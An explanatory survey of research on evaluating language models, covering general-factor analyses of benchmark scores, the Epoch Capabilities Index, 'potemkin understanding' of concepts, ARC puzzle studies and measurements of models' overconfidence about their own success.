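The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' own authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome, so the problem was not limited to one model.

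Good scores on programming benchmarks had been a fair guide to how agents would do on part of this work, but a poor guide to whether the whole would satisfy an expert. However, two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and researchers who have already answered a question their own way may be hard to please. A fairer comparison would have these researchers judge work by people and by agents without knowing which was which.

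Some systems do well alone but not when people use them. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as call an ambulance or look after themselves at home. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either one of three language models or whatever that person would normally use, such as a search engine.

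When the researchers gave the same situations directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the models did so less than 34.5% of the time. They chose the right course of action in less than 44.2% of cases, compared with 56.3% for the models alone. The people who used a model did no better on either question than the people without one.

People who choose to ask a chatbot may differ from those who don't, but random assignment should have made the two groups similar. The comparison is therefore good evidence that access to these models did not help. The models usually named a relevant condition when they had the full description, so their medical knowledge was not the main problem. People often left out important details when they typed their questions, and they did not always adopt a correct suggestion.

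Doctors face the same difficulty with patients, and part of their skill is knowing what to ask. A written medical exam doesn't test this because it supplies all the facts. The researchers also replaced the people with simulated patients played by another language model, but the results did not predict how real people would do.

The trial tested models that are now old, including GPT-4o. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but researchers would have to repeat the trial with real people to find out whether that helps.

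## Do scores on many tests reveal one general capability?

Researchers can't repeat a trial for every new model and every kind of work. They could test much less if models that do well on some tasks reliably did well on others.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single *general intelligence*, or *g*, explained this pattern. Later researchers found the same pattern in many populations, as Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. One number per person usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in a set of test scores and helps predict how people will do at school and work.

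The pattern is at least as strong in language models. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one number per model accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

### One number behind several scores

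The simplest way to express Spearman's idea is the *one-factor model*, which is an equation and not an AI model:

score of model *i* on test *j* = *a*ⱼ + *λ*ⱼ*θ*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

- *θ*ᵢ is the general ability of model *i*, which is the same for every test. An average model has an ability of 0.
- *a*ⱼ is the score that an average model should get on test *j*.
- *λ*ⱼ, the *loading*, is the number of points by which the score on test *j* rises for each extra unit of ability.
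- *e*ᵢⱼ is the error, which covers everything else that affected this score, such as lucky guesses or a skill that only this test requires.

Suppose four models take tests of mathematics, coding and history. An average model should score 50, 60 and 80, and the loadings are 20, 10 and 4. Model D has an ability of 1.5, so it should score 50 + 20 × 1.5 = 80 in mathematics. It scores 82, so the error is 2. The table gives each score, with the predicted score in brackets.

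| Model | Ability | Mathematics | Coding | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | 22 (20) | 46 (45) | 73 (74) |
| B | −0.5 | 38 (40) | 52 (55) | 79 (78) |
| C | 0.5 | 58 (60) | 68 (65) | 83 (82) |
| D | 1.5 | 82 (80) | 74 (75) | 85 (86) |

Scores on any two of these tests have a correlation above 0.95. If a fifth model scores 70 in both mathematics and coding, its ability must be about 1, and we can predict that it will score 84 in history.

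In practice, researchers see only the scores, so they estimate the abilities and loadings by choosing the values that best fit those scores. The scale is arbitrary, because doubling every ability and halving every loading would give the same predictions. Researchers can also give each model several abilities and each test a separate loading for each ability. Fitting such equations is called *factor analysis*.

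Now suppose that models A to D have 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Ability rises by exactly one unit each time size doubles, so we can predict the scores just as well from size alone.

### Is the general factor just size?

Kearns suspects that something like this has happened in studies of real models. For example, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in their scores. Factor analysis doesn't account for a model's size, because psychologists developed it for people, who have no equivalent. Kearns therefore argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size.

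A second method, *observational scaling laws*, comes from computer science. Ordinary scaling laws predict how much a model improves as its developers increase its size, training data and computation. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues instead reduced each model's benchmark scores to three numbers and used those to predict its other scores. They calculated the three numbers by *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. Kearns objects that this method doesn't account for measurement error, so the effect of a confusingly worded test becomes part of the estimated capability.

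Kearns proposes a *structured capabilities model*, which takes model size from scaling laws and the error term from factor analysis. Size helps predict several capabilities, which in turn predict test scores. Two AI models of the same size can still differ in capability, and a model can score higher or lower than its capabilities would suggest. Scores follow an S-shaped curve because they level off near the guessing rate and near 100%.

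Kearns fitted these equations to the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of multiple-choice questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. In one group the model has to detect sarcasm, and in another it has to name a shape from the code that draws it.

Ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. The structured model instead found three main capabilities, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first mattered most for simple tasks such as counting objects, the second for tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third for keeping track of several steps.

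The results only partly support Kearns's conclusion that the single general factor was an illusion produced by size. When the equations used the S-shaped curve but left out size, they gave almost the same three capabilities (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor probably came mostly from fitting straight lines to curved data. Size also accounted for less than half of the variation in the dominant factor, and for only a quarter in Ilić and Gignac's study.

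To test prediction, Kearns left out one group of questions at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. The lowest 80% of the scores on the missing group then served to work out how much each capability mattered for it, and the equations had to predict the top 20%. The structured model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. (These errors are on a transformed scale, not in percentage points.)

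The structured model beat observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 groups of questions, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.637). About 70% of the structured model's average advantage came from one group. Both methods more clearly beat predictions from size alone, doing better on all 19 groups. A model's other scores therefore contain information about it that its size does not. But this test was easier than predicting results on a new benchmark, because the weaker models' scores on the missing questions were already available.

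### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a single number for each model, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(*α*_b(*C*_m − *D*_b))

Here *C*_m is the model's capability, *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α*_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If *α*_b is 1, a model one unit more capable should score 73%, and a model two units more capable should score 88%.

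The equation doesn't require every model to take the same tests. If an old model and a newer one have both taken an easy benchmark, and the newer one and the latest have both taken a hard one, it can place all three on the same scale. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations.

Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It compares the index to an IQ test and says the index is meant to capture a "broad, underlying capability useful across many tasks". It also warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good in its own field, and that developers can raise a model's score by training it for particular benchmarks.

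Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't cleanly capture what a model can do. They used one because it was the simplest option and they wanted to see whether it would be informative. They compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. They used about 60% of the models to find a formula for predicting time horizons from the estimates, then tested it on the rest. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This is good evidence that combining tests helps, but newer models do better on almost everything, so any two measures of progress would agree to some extent.

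Several Claude models scored higher than their capability estimates predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming tasks, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Someone choosing a model for either kind of task would miss useful information by looking only at the index.

### Rating what each question demands

A single index can't explain why the same model does well on one mathematics test and badly on another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the questions instead of the scores, rating how much each question demands on 18 scales. These cover areas of knowledge, abilities such as logical reasoning, and other sources of difficulty such as how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more". A question about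 where someone will look for an object that was moved without her knowing might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way, using written descriptions and examples for every level. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five people. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale.

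Comparing a model's abilities with a test's demands can explain results that seem contradictory. Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in the published version that a small DeepSeek model got 90.5% of GSM8K right but only 13.3% of the hard questions in OlymMATH, another mathematics benchmark. The model's quantitative ability was 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands only 2, while the hard OlymMATH questions demand about 4 or 5 on several scales. A third benchmark, GPQA, demands less reasoning than the easy part of OlymMATH, but the model scored only 59.1% on it because its questions also require a lot of scientific knowledge.

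Factor analysis estimates a model's ability from the scores of a whole group of models, so adding models to the group can change the estimate. With demand ratings, the estimate depends only on the model's own answers, and retiring an old benchmark or adding a harder one should not change it much.

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. For each model, they trained a program on the ratings of questions the model had already answered. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time for new questions from familiar tasks, 81% for new tasks and 75% for new benchmarks. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time. On new tasks and benchmarks, the program predicted better than a fine-tuned language model that was given the questions themselves.

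These predictions don't show that a model has 18 separate abilities. Some of the demands tend to rise together, and the program also took into account how unusual each question was and how easy its answer was to guess. The ratings cover only text, and few questions reach the highest level. Demand ratings can explain a failure better than a single index, but their accuracy falls as questions become less familiar.

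### What could make the scores rise together?

Spearman's critics pointed out that correlated scores need not have a single cause. Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary from *g* as something in the mind that makes people do well on tests. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the summary could exist without any such cause. Suppose a person has 100 unrelated small abilities, and every test draws on 50 of them chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 25 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, even though no ability is general.

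Developers can also make unrelated abilities improve together. A school with a large budget may have both a better orchestra and a better football team, even though practising one activity doesn't improve the other. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies success on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want all of them.

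Epoch AI found one small result that favours the contingent world. The main component captured about half of the variation in scores, and a weak second component separated Claude models from the rest. Models that scored high on the second component were good at acting as agents but less good at mathematics and vision. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and the benefits apparently did not extend fully to mathematics. But the second component was barely distinguishable from noise, and Epoch AI doesn't consider it strong evidence.

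Model size could also partly explain why scores rise together. When Kearns removed the effect of parameter count, the average correlation between the 19 groups of questions fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining correlation might come from a real general ability, or from better training data and methods, which parameter count doesn't measure.

Epoch AI warns that comparing models from very different years inflates the correlations between test scores, because an early model will do worse than a recent one on almost any test. Krakauer therefore analysed models from different periods separately. One component accounted for 92% of the variation in 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after models trained to reason at length appeared in late 2024. The drop may mean that models are becoming more specialised, but the two periods contained only eight and four models, so it could easily be an accident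 of which models had complete results.

Scores on different tests may correlate partly because the tests are too similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its single factor as evidence of a general capability, but also as a weakness of current benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. A high score on one mathematics benchmark therefore predicts high scores on other mathematics benchmarks only slightly better than it predicts high scores on coding benchmarks.

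Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that one mechanism inside a model handles all the tests, because correlations compare models with one another. To find such a mechanism, researchers would have to weaken a part of one model and see whether all its scores fell. For this reason, Kearns makes no causal claim.

### Is prediction enough?

Someone who uses the index can reply that a capability claim means only that a system will succeed across a stated range of tasks. If scores on some tests reliably predict success on the others, it doesn't matter whether one ability or many produced them. Employers can likewise hire people for their good exam results without knowing how the brain produces those results.

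This is a good reply as long as whatever made the scores rise together continues to do so. In the deep world, a model with a high number should do well even on a task that no developer had prepared it for, but in the contingent world, it should do well only on the kinds of task that developers had worked on. Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for, but outsiders can't be sure which tasks are unusual because they don't know what the models have seen in training.

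In the worked example, we predicted a history score of 84 for the fifth model from its results in mathematics and coding. That prediction is reasonable if its developers trained it in the same way as the other four. But if they trained it almost entirely on mathematics and code, it could get the same scores in the 70s in those subjects and score far below 84 in history.

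## Does a model that explains a concept correctly also apply it?

Teachers also use a pupil's definition of a term to predict what else she can do. If she can say that a haiku is a three-line poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables, they expect her to be able to recognise a haiku and write one. Language models can define almost any term in a textbook, but their definitions may be less reliable evidence of their other abilities.

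### Why a few questions are enough for people

An exam can include only a tiny share of the possible questions about a concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams still work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. A pupil who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question can reveal her mistake.

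The researchers define an *interpretation* of a concept as a rule that accepts or rejects every possible example of it. Only one interpretation is correct. A *keystone* is a set of questions, none of them unnecessary, on which anyone with a mistaken interpretation of the kind people actually have would get at least one wrong.

Suppose pupils interpret "haiku" in only three ways, one right and two wrong, and a model interprets it in a fourth way that no pupil would think of. The table shows which poems the pupils and the model call haiku.

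| Syllables in the poem | Correct pupil (5-7-5) | Mistaken pupil (5-8-5) | Mistaken pupil (any three lines) | Model (middle line two syllables longer than the others) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5-8-5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4-6-4 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone by itself for the pupils, because both mistaken pupils accept it. The model correctly rejects it but is still wrong about the 4-6-4 poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

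An exam written for people is sure to test a model's understanding of a concept only if the model can't misunderstand the concept in ways that people don't. The researchers accept that a model with a good score will probably do equally well on more questions from the same exam, but they doubt whether it can use the concept in other ways.

### From definition to use

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, nine came from game theory (the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people do), and eleven were psychological biases, such as carrying on with something only because of what it has already cost. The keystone for each concept was its definition, because we normally trust a person who can clearly define a haiku to know what one is. After defining the concept, each model had to use it in three ways:

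- **Classification:** say whether an example fits the concept.
- **Generation:** write an example that meets extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity".
- **Editing:** change an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it was asked to write in this scheme, it chose words that didn't rhyme, then correctly said that they didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues believe no person would give this combination of answers, which is too strong because someone who can't think of a rhyme may knowingly write a bad one. But anyone who could explain the scheme would rarely get stuck on an easy verse.

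The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. These are the percentages of correct answers on the other tasks when the definition was right:

| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 71.5 | 57 | 64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.5 | 77 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5 | 62 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73 | 59 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.5 | 62 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.5 | 61 | 48 |
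| Qwen2-VL | 67 | 38 | 48 |
| All models | 72.5 | 60 | 60 |

The researchers report these results as *potemkin rates*, the share of questions about a concept that a model gets wrong after defining it correctly. Guessing would get 50% of classification questions right, so they double the share for classification to give a model that only guesses a rate of 1. The average of 72.5% correct therefore becomes 2 × 0.275 = 0.55. They don't double the rates for generation and editing, which are both 0.40.

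The models got 27.5% of the classification questions wrong, and the figure of 0.55 is double that error rate. It could easily be misread as meaning that they got more than half wrong. The doubling isn't arbitrary, because a model that knew 45% of the answers and guessed the other 55% would also score 72.5% on average. The rate is therefore the share of answers such a model would have to guess. But there is no evidence that the models either knew an answer or guessed blindly, and the plain percentages are easier to understand.

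### How much of the gap is misunderstanding?

Some of the failures may have little to do with understanding the concepts. On generation tasks, the models failed an average of 16% of the time with psychological biases, 40% with literary techniques and 71% with game theory, where Gemini and Qwen failed every time. One of the game theory tasks required a three-by-three table of payoffs in which all the numbers were different and a set number of outcomes were *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. A student who understands Pareto optimality could still lose track of the numbers.

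The classification results have a different weakness, which is that some of the correct answers are open to dispute. The examples of psychological biases were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged each post and the majority's answer counted as correct, so a model could lose a point for agreeing with the one who was outvoted. The models averaged about 65% on these posts, compared with 79% in game theory, where the answers are less open to dispute.

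A more basic objection is that people can also define things they can't apply. Students memorise definitions for exams, and many people who can recite the syllable pattern of a haiku would miscount when writing one. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to a group of people, so we don't know how large the gap between defining and applying would be for them.

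They have two replies. They respond to the objection that the tasks were simply too hard by presenting selected mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. These examples are good evidence that such mistakes happen, but not that they make up most of the errors.

Asking for one definition may be too weak a test, so the paper includes a simulation in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass the keystone. This only slightly improved its chances of answering ten further questions correctly. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard. A model with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, will get all ten right only 60% of the time. If its chance on each question is 72.5%, it will do so only 4% of the time.

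Without a comparison with people, the study can't establish that models misunderstand concepts in ways people don't. It still shows that a correct definition was a poor guide to whether these models could use the concept, so a school that wanted one of them to mark poetry homework should have tested it on poems.

### When a model marks its own work

A model that fails to apply a concept may have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, like the pupil who always writes 5-8-5, or it may have no stable idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. They then showed each model its own answers in a separate conversation and asked whether they fitted the concept. A model with a consistent but mistaken idea should classify its answers the same way both times.

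On average, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time (0.22 after doubling). GPT-4o did so 32% of the time and OpenAI's o3-mini less than 2%. Inconsistency may therefore explain many of GPT-4o's failures, but a consistent model can still be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only 2% of the time, yet it failed about half of the editing tasks.

A model may be unable to judge what it can produce. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) reports experiments with text and images in which models were often better at generating things than at understanding them, although the results varied between tasks. We usually expect the opposite of people, since most can recognise a good sonnet long before they can write one.

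Mancoridis and colleagues also developed an automatic version of their test that works in any subject. When a model correctly answered a question from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, it had to write and answer five related questions, and write a subtly wrong version of each answer. The same model then marked the answers. In one case, a Claude model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its own answer wrong.

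The models' marks differed from the expected marks 31% of the time, or 0.62 when doubled. The researchers call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding. They reason that if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the mark is wrong, and either error counts as misunderstanding. The test misses cases where a model makes the same mistake in both its answer and its mark.

Some disagreements may have causes other than misunderstanding a concept. The models were instructed to accept an answer only if its reasoning was completely correct, so a model might reject the right answer because its explanation was clumsy. A model might also fail to make the deliberately wrong version wrong enough. The procedure gives a lower bound on how often something went wrong in writing, answering or marking.

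The two self-marking tests also ranked the models very differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves most often about their own examples, but were among the three most consistent models in the automatic test. Gemini 2.0's disagreement rate rose from about 5% in the first test to 43% in the automatic one. We would expect two tests of how well a model understands concepts to give similar rankings, so this suggests poor convergent validity. However, the tests covered different subjects, which could explain part of the difference.

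### Do newer models have the same problem?

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adapted the method to newer models, replacing textbook concepts with puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the oldest benchmark in the series that includes the ARC-AGI-3 games. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, such as every shape turning blue. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

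Beger and colleagues added five other tasks that use the rule. A model had to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five pairs of grids follow it, make up a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. Computer programs checked every answer. Memorised textbook definitions don't help, because the model has to infer each rule from the examples.

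On 400 public puzzles, the five models solved between 63% and 89% in the usual way, but passed all five additional tests on only 21% to 58%. Each model's score fell by 25 to 52 percentage points. Much of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test. A model with an 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time if the results were independent. Every model passed all five more often than it would have if its results were independent, because some puzzles were easier than others.

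To separate misunderstanding from ordinary unreliability, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had passed all five tests. It failed at least once 25.5% of the time when it took each of the five tests once, compared with 20.2% when it took a single test five times. The difference of about five percentage points nearly disappeared when the researchers left out the test in which the model makes up a pair. Most of GPT-5.4's failures on these puzzles therefore look like lapses that repeating one test would also have found.

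Beger and colleagues see stronger evidence in models contradicting rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program passed the puzzle's own examples but the model's answer on another test was wrong, the program agreed with that answer only 21% of the time. A low figure is almost guaranteed, however, because a program that captures the true rule cannot produce a wrong answer. The finding does rule out the explanation that the model had settled on a slightly wrong rule and followed it everywhere. But the model wrote the program and gave the other answer in separate conversations, so it may have inferred the rule correctly in one and not in the other.

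The wider set of tests was still useful for choosing a model. Kimi K2.5 solved the fewest puzzles in the usual way (63.4%, compared with 72.9% for MiniMax M2.5). But it passed all five tests on 38.6% of them, nearly twice MiniMax's 20.6%, and matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was 24 points ahead on the usual task.

The researchers also made 50 new puzzles that no model could have seen. The models passed all five tests on only 1% to 8% of these. They were particularly bad at spotting plausible mistakes. GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of the wrong grids people had produced for the new puzzles, compared with 8% for the public ones, although the researchers had created some of the new mistakes specially. The models mostly ran on low-effort settings, and again nobody gave people the five tests. These newer models still can't reliably use a rule in every way we might expect, but it's unclear how much better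 people would do.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also solve a puzzle but give an explanation that misses the idea the puzzle tests. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for both the finished grid and the rule. They used 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, an easier set built around 16 simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

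The researchers sorted the rules by whether they captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or didn't fit the examples. In one puzzle, the solver has to return the middle colour in a row. Claude's rule was to list the colours that appear least often and pick the second on the list. This rule fitted every example and happened to give the right answer, but it has nothing to do with being in the middle.

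When the models received the puzzles as text, with a digit for each colour, o3 solved 75.6% of them. People, who saw pictures, solved 73%. But the models' correct grids came with unintended or incorrect rules much more often:

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
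| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The human figures are less certain because the researchers couldn't classify some people's answers (last column). Even without those answers, about 9% of people's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 27% of o3's.

Many unintended rules relied on the digits. In one puzzle about "above and below", o3's rule depended on which colour had the larger number, although the numbers were only labels. People looking at coloured squares couldn't have used this shortcut. They might have used it if they had seen digits, but Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They dispute the common assumption that a model with a high score on the text version must be using the same ideas as people.

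This kind of shortcut should fail when the labels change. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers replaced the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&" and tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on ARC-AGI-1. It solved 77% and 81% of the puzzles in two runs with digits, but 63% and 67% with symbols. The model may have relied on the numbers, or it may just have had less practice at reading grids of punctuation marks.

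With pictures, by contrast, the models stated the intended rule more often than they got the grid right. o3 did best, getting 29.2% of the grids right when it could run its own programs and stating the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. Gemini got only 5.8% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often misread the size of a grid or put an object slightly in the wrong place. As in the potemkin experiments, they could explain what to do and still fail to do it, but here misreading the picture, which is a separate problem from working out the rule, plausibly explains some of the failures.

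All of this depends on whether the stated rules are connected to how the models found their answers. For all three models, more than 90% of the grids matched their stated rules. A match is weak evidence when the grid is correct, because the model could have found the answer another way, as the boy who recited the textbook method of long division did. A wrong grid with exactly the mistake its rule would produce is better evidence, because that is unlikely to be a coincidence.

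A model's explanation can also change from one attempt to the next. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the puzzles three times, each model's rules fell into the same group all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases, though the overall proportion of rules in each group stayed fairly stable. A model that gives an unintended rule on one attempt may therefore give the intended one on the next, so its explanation of a single puzzle is poor evidence of how it usually solves such puzzles.

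### Ten grids for every rule

A rule that happens to work on one new grid will often fail on another, so testing a model on many grids can catch shortcuts without relying on its explanations. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles around the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids per puzzle. The best openly available model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the individual grids right, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

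The lower figure probably underestimates how many rules the models had worked out, because a model that fully understood a rule could still get one grid in ten wrong. The successes were also not spread at random. If each grid had had an independent 63.5% chance of success, a model would have completed only about 1% of the puzzles.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. Puzzles that called for the same operation, such as moving, removing or recolouring an object, produced similar activity even when their rules were quite different. Puzzles about the same idea, such as being inside or outside something, grouped much less clearly. This fits the evidence from the stated rules that models often solve these puzzles without organising them around the designers' intended ideas. But to recolour the objects inside a box, a model needs some way to tell which objects are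 inside, and that information may be present in a form that doesn't determine how the puzzles group.

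## Can a model say what it can do and what it has learned?

When a model states a rule for a puzzle, researchers can rarely be sure that it used the rule to find its answer. Other self-reports are easier to check. If a model estimates a 90% chance that it will fix a bug, researchers can have it try. If it reports that it writes insecure code, they can read its code.

### How to score a forecast

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches results. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives itself a 70% chance of success on each of many tasks, it succeeds on about 70% of them.

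Suppose a pupil looks through ten problems before she starts. She gives herself a 90% chance of solving each of five problems and a 70% chance of solving each of the others.

| Her forecast | Problems | Solved | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 70% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 80% on average | 10 | 4 | 40% |

She is overconfident by 40 percentage points, but her forecasts are still informative because she did better on the problems she felt surer about. To measure this, researchers pair each solved problem with each unsolved one and count how often the solved one had the higher forecast, with ties counting as half. The pupil has 24 such pairs. The solved problem had the higher forecast in 12, the lower in 2, and tied in 10, so her ranking score is 17 out of 24, or 71%. Random forecasts would score 50%.

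A classmate who gives each of ten problems a 40% chance, and also solves four, is right on average. But his ranking score is only 50%, and he can't use his forecasts to decide which problems to skip.

Overconfidence is roughly like the response criterion in signal detection theory, and ranking is roughly like sensitivity. If the pupil subtracts 40 points from every forecast, she will be right on average, but her ranking score will stay the same.

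### Forecasts before a short task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Each model read a task and estimated its chance of solving it in one attempt, then did the task in a separate conversation. The researchers warned in the prompt that a failure after a confident forecast would have very bad consequences.

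Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable models were not generally better forecasters, although the more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones. The researchers turned off written reasoning because a model that could reason first might solve the task before giving its forecast. The results may therefore underestimate how well a reasoning model could predict its success.

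The models' stated chances of success were a good guide to their choices. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, with $1 for a correct program and a $1 penalty for a wrong one. Each job had a 50% chance of being one that the model could do. The models mostly accepted a job when their stated chance of success was above some threshold and declined it otherwise.

The models remained overconfident after seeing their own failures. After eight jobs, all of them still predicted that they would succeed more than half the time. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more on the later jobs, mainly because they accepted fewer of them and not because they had become better at picking out the ones they could do.

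Some newer models are still overconfident even after answering. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence in its answers was about 98%, while its accuracy was about 82%. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in one of the two test conditions and mildly overconfident in the other.

Another way to test whether models know their limits is to ask them to write a multiple-choice question that they would get wrong. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), nearly all the models wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew. This is weaker evidence than a wrong forecast, because writing such a question normally requires knowing the answer.

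### Forecasts for long tasks

An agent gains information as it works through a task, but its forecasts do not always improve. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked for a new forecast after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models had significantly better ranking scores after finishing than after the first step.

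Some of this overconfidence may come from the benchmark, because a model can fix a bug as it predicted and still fail one of the faulty tests that OpenAI later found.

The wording of the request also matters. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from a harder programming benchmark. After each attempt, a new agent built on the same model reviewed the repair and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, but 35% of the repairs were correct. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

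When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate, overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad repairs, which is what a stricter criterion alone would produce. The other two agents lowered theirs more for bad repairs, but the difference could be due to chance. Poor elicitation can therefore explain part of the overconfidence. It explains the ranking scores less convincingly, since they were 51% to 58% with the ordinary request and still only 55% to 64% with the request to find bugs.

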